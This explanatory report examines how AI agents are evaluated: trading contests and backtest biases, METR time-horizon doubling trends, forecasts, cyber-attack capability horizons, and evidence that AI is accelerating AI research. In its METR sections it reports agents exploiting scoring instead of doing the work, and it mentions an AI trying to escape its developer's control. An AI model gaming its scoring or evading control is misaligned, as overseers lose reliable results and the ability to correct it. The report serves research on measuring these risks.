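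Nof1 plans a longer contest and comparisons with simple strategies such as buying and holding, but Season 2 had not started by 27 November 2026. Jim Moran, who writes the Flat Circle blog, told ThinkAdvisor (2026) that most public experiments are too short and noisy to support firm conclusions. His count of results across contests is more informative than any single winner. Sina reports that only two of the 11 live contests Moran tracks had a positive median return.

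### Why longer backtests can still mislead

Researchers can get longer records from backtests, which simulate trading a strategy on past prices. Backtests have their own errors, some of which don't shrink as the record gets longer.

Backtests suffer from survivorship bias when they leave out companies that failed. Suppose nine of ten stocks gain 10% and the tenth becomes worthless. The survivors' average return is 10%, but the average for all ten is −1%. Backtesting with today's members of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, on prices from 2004 causes a similar error, since many of them are in the index only because their shares rose.

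Studies of investment funds estimate that survivorship bias inflates returns by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points a year, according to *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026). At the upper end, this would inflate the final value by about 20% over twenty years, so a longer backtest can make the error worse. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that figures for funds do not carry over directly to tests of agents on stocks. Of the 164 papers reviewed in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), only 1.2% acknowledged survivorship bias, while 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead bias.

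Look-ahead bias means using information that nobody had at the time. Language models make it especially hard to avoid, because a model trained in 2024 has probably read about what happened to Tesla's shares in 2020. Restricting its searches to old documents is not enough. Kong and colleagues cite evidence that searches limited to pre-2020 pages can return results influenced by the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, because search engines rank pages using later clicks and links.

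Choosing test days at random can cause a related error, because developers may then tune the agent on days later than the ones they test it on. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* (2026) reports that in 26 of 28 runs, agents scored more than 0.2 higher on random days than on a private test. That gap is large, because the score was a rank correlation, which cannot exceed 1. Testing in chronological order narrowed the gap.

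Data-snooping means trying many strategies on the same data and reporting the best. Xu and colleagues point out that the risk setting for FinMem, a trading agent from 2023, was chosen because it had the highest return in the test period. Suppose a team tries four prompts with three memory settings each, and none of the 12 combinations has any skill. If their results are independent, then on average the best will show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.3 over six months, 1.6 over a year and 0.8 over four years. A longer record therefore reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

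### Two decades instead of six months

Li and colleagues built a backtesting system called FINSABER to reduce these errors. They tested FinMem and another published agent, FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024. For each one-year window, they chose stocks from companies that were in the S&P 500 when the window began, including those that later left the stock market. They used four selection methods, such as picking at random or favouring stocks that had recently risen, and each method covered between 63 and 91 different stocks. They then compared the agents with simpler strategies on the same stocks.

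| Strategy, on randomly chosen stocks | Average annual return | Average Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 |
| ARIMA, a standard statistical forecast | 6.9% | 0.26 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 |

FinAgent earned more than buy and hold on stocks that had recently risen, 14.0% a year against 9.9%, but its average Sharpe ratio was lower, at 0.10 against 0.38. Neither agent showed a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market would explain. The models may also have memorized some of the period from their training data, but that would have helped the agents, so it can't explain why they did badly.

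Li and colleagues conclude that the agents are too cautious when markets rise and too aggressive when markets fall. The claim about falling markets has little support, because they define a falling market as a calendar year in which the S&P 500 lost at least 20%, and 2008 is probably the only such year in the data. The agents ran on GPT-4o and similar models, so the results are better evidence against the early claims than against agents built on current models.

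### A reversal that two months cannot explain

FinMem's results also proved unstable. Its developers reported a gain of 23.26% on Microsoft shares between 6 October 2022 and 10 April 2023. Li and colleagues list a loss of 22.04% for a window that starts one day earlier and ends two months later. In a survey of trading agents, *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen and Pham (2026) attribute the reversal to the slightly different window "with transaction costs included".

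The extra two months can't be the whole explanation. To go from a 23% gain to a 22% loss, the account would have had to fall 37% from its peak, but its largest fall in the longer window was 29%. Microsoft's shares also rose in those two months. The two figures must come from different runs. Li and colleagues took the 22% loss from the paper on FinCon, a rival system, and do not say that costs caused it.

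When Li and colleagues reran FinMem on the original window, with commissions, it lost 7.1% using GPT-4o mini and gained 12.8% using GPT-4o. Holding Microsoft shares returned 21.2%. Whether FinMem made or lost money therefore depended on the model, and perhaps on who ran the test, even over the same dates. This is good evidence that single short backtests are unreliable, but weak evidence about the effect of dates or costs.

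### Newer evidence on costs and rankings

In November 2026, Xu and colleagues assessed 18 studies of trading agents for six possible problems. No study fully documented when its information became available, what the model might have memorized, how it chose assets, what trading cost, or how it selected the final version of the agent. Of ten papers with usable dates and real market prices, eight had no continuous test of a year or longer. Four studies reported results for distinct market periods according to the review's text, though its table marks six. The sample was not random and the review relied on what researchers reported, so it can't show how many of the agents would make money.

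The reported Sharpe ratios of TradingAgents, a system in which several AI agents play different roles in an investment firm, were 5.60 to 8.21 for January to March 2024. The earlier formula gives t-statistics of 2.8 to 4.1 for those three months, so day-to-day luck is an unlikely explanation. But the test covered only Apple, Alphabet and Amazon, during what Nguyen and Pham describe as rallies in their shares, and the t-statistic doesn't account for a favourable choice of stocks or dates. In a one-year reproduction with five stocks, cited by Xu and colleagues, costs alone cut the ratio from 0.43 to 0.22. An agent with a true ratio of 0.22 would need a record of about 83 years to reach a typical t-statistic of 2.

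Assumptions about how orders go through can also change which agent ranks first. In *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, Xue (2026) compared five language models with seven simple strategies in 2,462 runs on artificial prices. Each run had only 12 decisions. In the ideal setting, every order went through immediately at the closing price, with only small fixed costs. The default setting added delays, partly filled orders and the effect of each order on the price.

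Xue used Kendall's tau to measure how well the rankings agreed. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they agree on half of the pairs. With two assets, tau was 0.82 in calm markets but 0.21 in volatile ones, where about 40% of pairs changed order. In the volatile market, simple strategies took all five top places in the ideal setting, while language models took four of the five in the default setting.

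The 95% intervals are wide, at 0.48 to 0.94 for the calm market and 0.00 to 0.52 for the volatile one. Xue doesn't claim that either group trades better. In the volatile market, tau for the same 11 strategies was 0.24 with two assets and 0.85 with ten. Rankings by total return were also more stable than rankings by Sharpe ratio, with a tau of 0.70 in the volatile market. The Sharpe ratio varies more because it also depends on the standard deviation, which here is estimated from only 12 returns.

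Subtracting costs from a leaderboard's results afterwards can't correct for this, because an agent's own costs explained almost none of its change in rank. Xue recommends rerunning the whole comparison under at least one other plausible set of assumptions and reporting how closely the rankings agree.

### What a short record can still show

Short live contests have an important advantage over backtests because a model can't have memorised prices that don't exist yet. A fixed model's record is free of this problem only from the end of its training. AI companies replace their models within months, so no current model has four years of live trading. Long records therefore tend to include prices the model could have memorised, and a good assessment needs both a long record and a short one that starts after training.

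A short record also measures risk much better than skill. With 17 daily returns, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 17%, or more if there are a few extreme days. That error can reorder agents with similar Sharpe ratios, but it is too small to hide a threefold difference in risk. GPT-5's 63% loss in 17 days is strong evidence that the setup allowed dangerously large bets, but weak evidence about how well GPT-5 predicts prices.

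Trading costs also show up quickly because they accumulate with every trade, whether or not the agent is lucky. Nguyen and Pham put the cost of buying and then selling at 0.1% to 0.2%, which adds up to 25 to 50 percentage points a year for an agent that does this daily. In Alpha Arena's first season, Gemini made 238 trades and Qwen made 43. A few weeks are enough to show that an agent trades too often for its profits to cover its costs.

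However, trading habits seen in one contest may not last. In Season 1.5, one Qwen account made 1,418 trades, while Grok made 158 under the same prompt. Sina reports that small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly alter how often a model trades, how much it bets and whether it bets on prices rising or falling. The contests cannot separate a model's own tendencies from the effects of its instructions. Testers could measure the effect of wording within a few weeks by running the same model with several differently worded prompts, side by side in the same market.

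## How the method changes the measured pace of progress

Results at one task length are a poor guide to how fast agents are improving. Suppose a company releases three versions of an agent, and each version's success curve has a slope β of 0.6.

| Version (all figures invented) | 50% horizon | Success on ten-minute tasks | Success on 100-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 hour | 75% | 6% |
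| Second | 8 hours | 91% | 18% |
| Third | 64 hours | 97% | 43% |

Each new version multiplies the horizon by eight, which is three doublings, and multiplies the odds of success on every task by 8^0.6, or about 3.5. A change of that size in the odds moves a success rate a lot when the rate is near 50% and very little when it is near 0% or 100%. A tester with only ten-minute tasks would therefore see gains of 16 and then 6 percentage points and might conclude that progress was slowing, while a tester with only 100-hour tasks would see gains of 12 and then 25 points and might conclude that it was accelerating.

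Measuring progress in doublings avoids this problem. If the best available horizon rises from *h*₁ to *h*₂ in *m* months, then

doubling time = *m*/log₂(*h*₂/*h*₁)

If the three versions came out a year apart, the doubling time would be four months throughout. METR uses more than two points, plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fitting a straight line.

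Forecasters rely heavily on the slope of that line. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

### METR's estimates since 2025

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By August, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had thought a much larger jump was possible, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by then, but it hadn't happened.

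METR's January 2026 suite gave faster growth for recent models.

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The starting year affects the measured pace more than the suite does. The first row didn't change between suites, partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so both calculations use the old figures for them.

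Measured growth was faster on the new suite because older models' horizons fell and newer models' horizons rose. The horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while that of Claude Opus 4.5, released two years later, rose from 289 minutes to 320. Between those two models, the horizon doubled 5.1 times on the old suite and 6.5 times on the new one, which shortens the doubling time from 4.8 months to 3.8 even though the models themselves hadn't changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It moved its tests to new software at the same time, but found this explained only a small part of the change.

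Forecasts from this period provide a rough check on which pace was right. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year and gave about a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by then. By November, according to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or one work week. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of roughly five hours a year earlier, from which a four-month doubling time predicts 40 hours and a seven-month one predicts 16. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its suite again in between.

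During the spring, the best models outgrew the January suite. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which affects the trend as well as individual models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, fits its own line to METR's data and follows METR's rule of leaving out models with measured horizons above 16 hours. The rule is sensible but can make growth look slower. A model with a true horizon of 15 hours stays in the data if chance lowers its measurement to 12 hours but is left out if chance raises it to 20. The remaining models near the limit therefore tend to have measurements that are too low, which flattens the line.

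METR published a new suite with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026. The accompanying post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the horizon's doubling time at 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with about 50-fold or 5-fold at the ends of the interval.

The size of the change depends on which earlier figure is used for comparison. Newsroom America reports that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, which would mean that little has changed. Four months is close to the January figure for models since 2023. Compared with the doubling every seven months that METR reported in March 2025, progress is almost twice as fast.

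The new estimate is about 110 days, which lies between January's estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. It is therefore not evidence that progress sped up during 2026, but it makes a return to the seven-month pace look unlikely. Longer tasks allow METR to test stronger agents, but the new estimate's interval is wider than January's, which ran from 107 to 161 days for models since 2023.

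A naive extrapolation from 40 hours in mid-November 2026 has the horizon reaching 200 hours, or five work weeks, in late July 2027. That is 2.3 doublings in a little over eight months. The ends of METR's interval give April and October 2027, and the old pace of one doubling every seven months gives March 2028. The result also depends on the starting date. METR plots models by release date, and Astra was already available in September, so counting from its release would move the projected date to June 2027 or earlier.

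### Errors of level and errors of slope

An error of level makes every horizon too long or too short by the same factor. It moves the whole line up or down without changing the doubling time, so it shifts every forecast date by the same amount. If the horizons are too long by a factor *c* and the doubling time is *D*, the delay is

delay = *D* × log₂(*c*)

A tenfold overstatement is 3.3 doublings. Correcting it makes the forecast date 12 months later if the doubling time is 3.6 months and 23 months later if it is seven months, so the same mistake shifts a forecast less when progress is faster.

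Moss's dispute with METR over 80% horizons is an example. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty and 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random, a 26-fold difference, or 4.7 doublings. With exponential growth and Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, this implies a 20-month shift in forecasts. Moss's own forecasts match this, with the expected date of a one-month horizon at 80% success moving from February 2029 to October 2030. Moss writes in the summary that the choice of definition shifts forecasts by no more than about a year, but the delay is near a year, at 11 to 14 months, only in the versions of the model where growth accelerates.

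An error in the slope is more serious because its effect grows. Suppose the invented agent's measured horizons of 1, 8 and 64 hours are 1, 2 and 4 times the true ones, perhaps because testers overestimate the length of long tasks. The true horizons are then 1, 4 and 16 hours, and the true doubling time is six months instead of four. Two versions later, the measured trend would predict 4,096 hours and the true trend 256, so the error would have grown from fourfold to sixteenfold.

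The effect on forecasts can be large within a few years. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the 80% horizon at about 30 minutes and its doubling time at roughly seven months. It calculated that if this pace continued, agents would complete software projects lasting days by the end of the decade. Growing from 30 minutes to 40 hours takes 6.3 doublings, which would be complete in late 2029 if each took seven months, or in early 2028 if each took 3.6 months.

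Several known problems affect the newest models most, so they distort the measured growth rate. METR's correction for noisy task lengths lowers the best 50% horizons of early 2026 by about 30% but has no substantial effect on those of models before Opus 4.5. Comparing two models gives a rough estimate of how much such errors matter. Between the GPT-4 version of November 2023 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon rose about 200-fold in 27 months, a doubling time of 3.5 months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 30% shorter, the doubling time was 3.8 months. If it was 60% shorter, the largest reduction that METR considered plausible, the doubling time was 4.3 months, which is still much faster than the seven-month trend.

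Cheating could have a similar effect. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers judged that in at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, the agent had illegitimately exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. For an agent with a horizon in this range and a slope of 0.6, removing 16% of its successes would nearly halve the horizon. METR looks for such runs and rescores them before it publishes a horizon, so the published figures should already exclude many of them. The runs it misses would exaggerate the pace of progress only if agents cheat more on long tasks than on short ones, or if newer agents cheat more than older ones.

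### Which checks left the doubling time alone

The doubling time has held up well when researchers reanalysed the same results in different ways. As described earlier, ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed it by less than 10%. Moss's statistical model, which treats difficulty quite differently from METR's, gave 4.3 months with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1, almost exactly METR's 131 days. METR's correction of its curve-fitting code in March 2026 cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, yet Metavert gives the doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days afterwards. (The later figure may also include models that METR added after January.)

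These checks are not independent, because they all use METR's tasks and runs. They show that the choice of analysis hardly affects the doubling time, but they would all miss a problem with the tasks. When METR changed its task suite in January, the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell by about a fifth, more than in any of the reanalyses. ErnestScribbler worries that stronger people may have done the harder tasks. This is untested, but if true, it would also bias the slope of the trend and therefore the doubling time.

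Changing the definition of the horizon can alter the doubling time far more. Under the human-relative definition described earlier, it was 1.9 months. Fithian and Nguyen's correction has a milder effect because it mainly reduces the apparent progress of models whose horizons passed through the flat region between 2 and 30 minutes. They do not challenge the exponential trend. METR's method doesn't use release dates to calculate horizons, so the straight line on the chart isn't built into the calculation.

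Naam challenges the slope most directly, finding that the gap between METR-based 80% horizons and companies' internal ones is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps described earlier for OpenAI and Google stayed constant, they would affect only the level of the trend and delay forecasts by about a year and a half at the November pace. A growing gap would make METR's trend a poor forecast of real work even after a correction for level.

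OpenAI's success rates point to faster growth than Naam's 80% horizons do. The slope between OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks and its four-to-eight-hour tasks was about 1.0 in March and 0.7 in October. With slopes in that range, the rise from 23% to 46% success on the shorter tasks means the horizon doubled every three to five months, close to METR's pace.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from measuring horizons at 80% success, which depends heavily on failures at short tasks. If agents keep failing a fifth of quick jobs because the instructions are unclear or the job is impossible, the 80% horizon will barely move however much they improve on long jobs. The success rates are also imperfect evidence, because OpenAI's researchers may have changed what they delegate. The internal data are good evidence that METR's horizons are too long for messy work, but much weaker evidence of how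 fast the true horizons are growing.

### Different work, different horizons

METR's suite consists mainly of software tasks, so its trend may not hold in other domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to other benchmarks, most of which have less detailed data on how long humans take. Horizons for science questions, maths contests and competitive programming ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. METR considers the result for any single benchmark noisy, but the results as a whole agreed with its software trend.

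In visual computer use, where an agent works from screenshots and uses mouse clicks, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a paper from November, still relies on this comparison and notes that the horizons were growing at similar rates. If so, agents are behind in computer use but are improving about as fast. A 40-fold gap is 5.3 doublings and a 100-fold gap is 6.6, so at 3.6 months per doubling, agents would reach any given horizon in computer use 19 to 24 months after reaching it in software. However, the figures come from models of mid-2025, and companies have put a lot of work into computer use since then, so the gap may well have changed.

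Epoch AI, a research group, checked several measures of AI capability for a recent acceleration and found it in three of them. All three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer automatically. Companies can therefore train models on such work by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for the successful ones. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where models have no external tools, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, which was too little to rule out an acceleration. Progress may be slower on work that is hard to check, including the judgment tasks that METR added in November.

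Even within software, a few tasks can affect the trend. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only six tasks of two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests. The essay suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all of them because Anthropic was cautious about teaching dangerous skills, and that a company could lengthen its models' horizons by training them on such contests. If several companies did this in the same year, METR's chart would seem to show rapid general progress even though the agents had mostly improved at one kind of work. Later suites are larger, which makes this harder.

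The same model can also have very different horizons depending on how it is allowed to work. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without letting it write out its reasoning before answering. Its 50% horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about a work week for Astra working as an agent. An earlier study by the same team, *Think Fast*, used data up to April 2026 to forecast horizons without written reasoning. Its median forecast was seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably reached 30 minutes within months, though the estimate is rough because it passed so many of the tasks. The forecast was far too slow, which shows that an extrapolation can fail even when the past trend is smooth.

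### Exponential growth or something faster

Exponential growth means a constant doubling time. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, growth is faster than exponential. The two kinds of growth lead to very different forecasts a few years ahead. In this invented example, the first doubling takes four months in both cases.

| Time since start (all figures invented) | Growth if every doubling takes four months | Growth if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
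|---|---|---|
| One year | 8-fold | 10-fold |
| Two years | 64-fold | 415-fold |
| Three years | 512-fold | 3.8 million-fold |

In the second case, the doubling times add up to 40 months, so the horizon would be infinite by then. Real agents cannot follow that trend for long, but the two cases would be hard to tell apart in the first year. After a year, their horizons would differ by a factor of only 1.3, and METR's error bars for a single model have usually been about a factor of two in each direction.

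METR's data have the same limitation. Moss fitted four growth curves to results from the January 2026 suite. In the simplest, models' ability rises in a straight line over time, which makes their horizon grow exponentially. In two others, ability can accelerate, and in the fourth it levels off. All four predicted the existing results about equally well, but their forecasts diverged.

| Shape of growth | Expected date of a one-month horizon | Expected date of a 125-year horizon |
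|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law, which can accelerate | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic, which accelerates | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

These dates are for 50% success. Moss also tried a model in which ability becomes infinite on some future date. The data barely moved the estimate of that date from where Moss's starting assumptions had put it.

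METR argues that an exponential line fits the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. It rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown and because small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. This is a good argument against the extreme alternatives, but it doesn't rule out mild acceleration, and the comparison stops before most of the rapid growth of the past two years.

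A METR researcher replied to Moss that the older models would help distinguish between the shapes, and guessed that the best fits over the whole period would be an exponential and a power law that accelerates slightly. When Moss added the older models, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, but none of them fitted well around a bend in the data where slow growth gives way to faster growth.

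Another possible explanation for the bend is that companies found better training methods around 2024, which moved progress from one exponential trend to a steeper one. Epoch AI's finding that the acceleration is concentrated in easily checked work fits this explanation, as does METR's November estimate, which is no faster than its January figure for models since 2024. A single change of pace would make a curve fitted to all the data appear to be still accelerating. It would also make the seven-month average a poor forecast, since progress has not been that slow in any recent period.

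The case for continuing acceleration rests less on the curve than on the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, in which case each doubling should help to shorten the next. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the increase is due to AI. All of the update's forecasters now expect that AI will probably match an entire team of the best human researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The forecaster who expected the fastest progress had previously given this an even chance of happening before 2029. The evidence is less precise than the forecast, since METR would not be surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold.

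Whether progress is exponential also depends on the units. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. An agent whose horizon doubles every four months is improving exponentially in hours but linearly on Moss's ability score. Neither description is wrong, but they don't show whether going from one hour to two is as large an improvement as going from 100 hours to 200. This matters for claims that AI itself is improving exponentially, but not for forecasts of when agents will complete month-long tasks, because those forecasts measure tasks in hours.

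More data should eventually separate steady growth from accelerating growth. In the invented example, the two horizons differ by a factor of 6.5 after two years, which is well outside METR's usual error. But even the slower-growing horizon, starting from 40 hours, would by then reach 2,560 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Measuring a horizon that long would require tasks far longer than any METR has timed a person doing.

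## What horizons do and do not show about dangerous capabilities

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how quickly agents are getting better at cyberattacks so that governments can prepare. METR studies whether agents are speeding up AI research, which could make every other capability arrive sooner. Horizons help with both questions, but neither danger starts at a particular number of hours. Both also depend on how many attempts someone gets, the consequences of a failed attempt, and how closely the real work resembles the test.

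### Cyberattack horizons

AISI's main cyber suite consists of self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and uses experts' time estimates for the rest. Each agent gets a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from the first reasoning models in late 2024. That is close to the pace METR finds for software. The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump. Both are older than GPT-6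 Astra and Fable 5.2.

The suite was almost too easy to measure Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview passed all six every time. GPT-5.5 always passed five, and it always passed the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, agents fail so rarely that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable, but results under it understate what the models can do.

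Independent researchers have found similar doubling times. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five sets of cyber tasks that take experts between half a second and 25 hours. In a later study, Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested ten professional security experts and gave agents two million tokens per task (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*).

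| Study | Reliability level | Example horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | 50% | 6 minutes, best models | About 5 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 16 minutes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | About 3 hours, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.7 months since 2024 |

Horizons from different studies are not comparable. Going from six minutes to three hours takes five doublings, or about two years at the pace Peters found, but the two sets of models are only about eight months apart. Most of the difference must come from the tasks and the setup. A later note, *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), lists single-shot evaluations among the first study's limitations.

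The token budget can greatly change an agent's measured horizon. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus results, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when researchers reran its failed tasks with ten million tokens instead of two million. That is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the rate the study measured. Some of the gain may come from giving the agent a second try. Even so, a horizon measured with a small budget is a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

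### The same progress in success rates and steps

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers older models, reports cyber progress as a success rate. Models passed apprentice-level tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. A success rate is easier to understand than a horizon, but it has the ceiling described earlier, and the best models have already reached that ceiling on AISI's longest tasks.

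Counting steps captures partial progress. AISI has two "cyber ranges", simulated company networks on which an agent must carry out a long attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI records how many an agent completes on average for a given number of tokens, up to 100 million. An agent that always stops at step 20 has a success rate of zero, but its step count shows how close it came.

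Small improvements in an agent's success rate per step can greatly increase how often it finishes a task. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, those results would imply success rates of 98.4% and 96.3% per step, so a gap of about two percentage points per step would double the rate of complete attacks. With only ten attempts each, the difference between the two models could easily be chance. The newer Mythos version also finished the second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

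The ranges are easier than most real targets because nobody defends the networks and the agent starts with access to them. AISI says its results do not show how agents would perform against defended systems, and it is adding active defences to its tests.

None of these measures shows who can use the capability. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research organisation RAND, reports an experiment in which people had eight hours to solve practice hacking challenges using the chatbots of August 2025. The harder ones were very difficult even for participants with some security background, but people with no such expertise can now solve all of them using an AI agent. RAND adds that tests of attack alone leave out how AI helps defenders.

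### How reliable a dangerous agent has to be

AISI reports horizons at 80% success and Lyptus at 50%. The choice of success rate can change a horizon as much as years of progress would. A hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of three hours and a slope of 0.6, METR's approximate value for Opus 4.6 on METR's own tasks, would have an 80% horizon of 18 minutes and a 10% horizon of 117 hours, nearly 400 times as long. If horizons double every 5.7 months, growth of that size would take four years. With a slope of 1, the gap would equal about two and a half years of growth. The 10% figure is only a rough indication because it extends the curve far beyond any task in these suites.

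An attacker with a low success rate may still cause serious harm if attempts take few resources, can be repeated, and are easy to check for success. At a 10% success rate, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 52% for seven tries, 65% for ten and 95% for 29.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because an agent that has failed once is likely to fail again for the same reason. In each row of this table, the agent succeeds on 10% of first tries against a randomly chosen target.

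| Type of target (all figures invented) | 1 try | 10 tries at the same target | 50 tries at the same target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every target gives a 10% chance | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| One in five gives a 50% chance, the rest none | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| One in ten always falls, the rest never do | 10% | 10% | 10% |

METR's repeated runs look more like the lower rows than the top one. But correlated failures protect a particular organisation much better than they protect organisations in general. An attacker who doesn't care which target falls can try ten different targets once each. If the targets are unrelated, the chance of at least one success is then 65% in all three rows. It would be lower if the agent lacked a skill that all ten targets required.

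High reliability matters more when a failure can expose the attacker. Suppose each failed try has a probability *d* of ending the campaign, and the tries are otherwise independent. The chance of eventually succeeding is

*p*/(*p* + *d*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the chance of success on each try. For an agent with *p* = 10%, this is 36% if defenders catch one failure in five and 18% if they catch half. An agent with *p* = 90% would still succeed 95% of the time when defenders catch half of its failures. A 10% horizon would therefore exaggerate the danger to a well-monitored network. An 80% horizon would understate the danger from work that an attacker can repeat in private.

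The same distinction applies to AI research. A 10% success rate can be enough for cheap changes that an automatic test can check, but not for an expensive experiment that nobody will repeat. An AI system trying to escape its developer's control might get only one chance before people notice, so the relevant success rate could be 99% or higher, and horizons are hardest to measure at such high rates.

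### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that donations fund METR.

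METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks is roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. AECI is measured in points, unlike a time horizon, which is measured in hours. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous dprkay (2026) gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before.

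The estimated speed-up depends on which models the calculation includes and what shape the trend takes.

| Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
| dprkay's version, with a one-off jump at Mythos | 1.63, after the jump |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
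| Full range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The second row comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. The internal models make that explanation hard to defend. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Its index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

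METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up applies only to the current pace. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, but thinks other factors had a larger role in late 2025.

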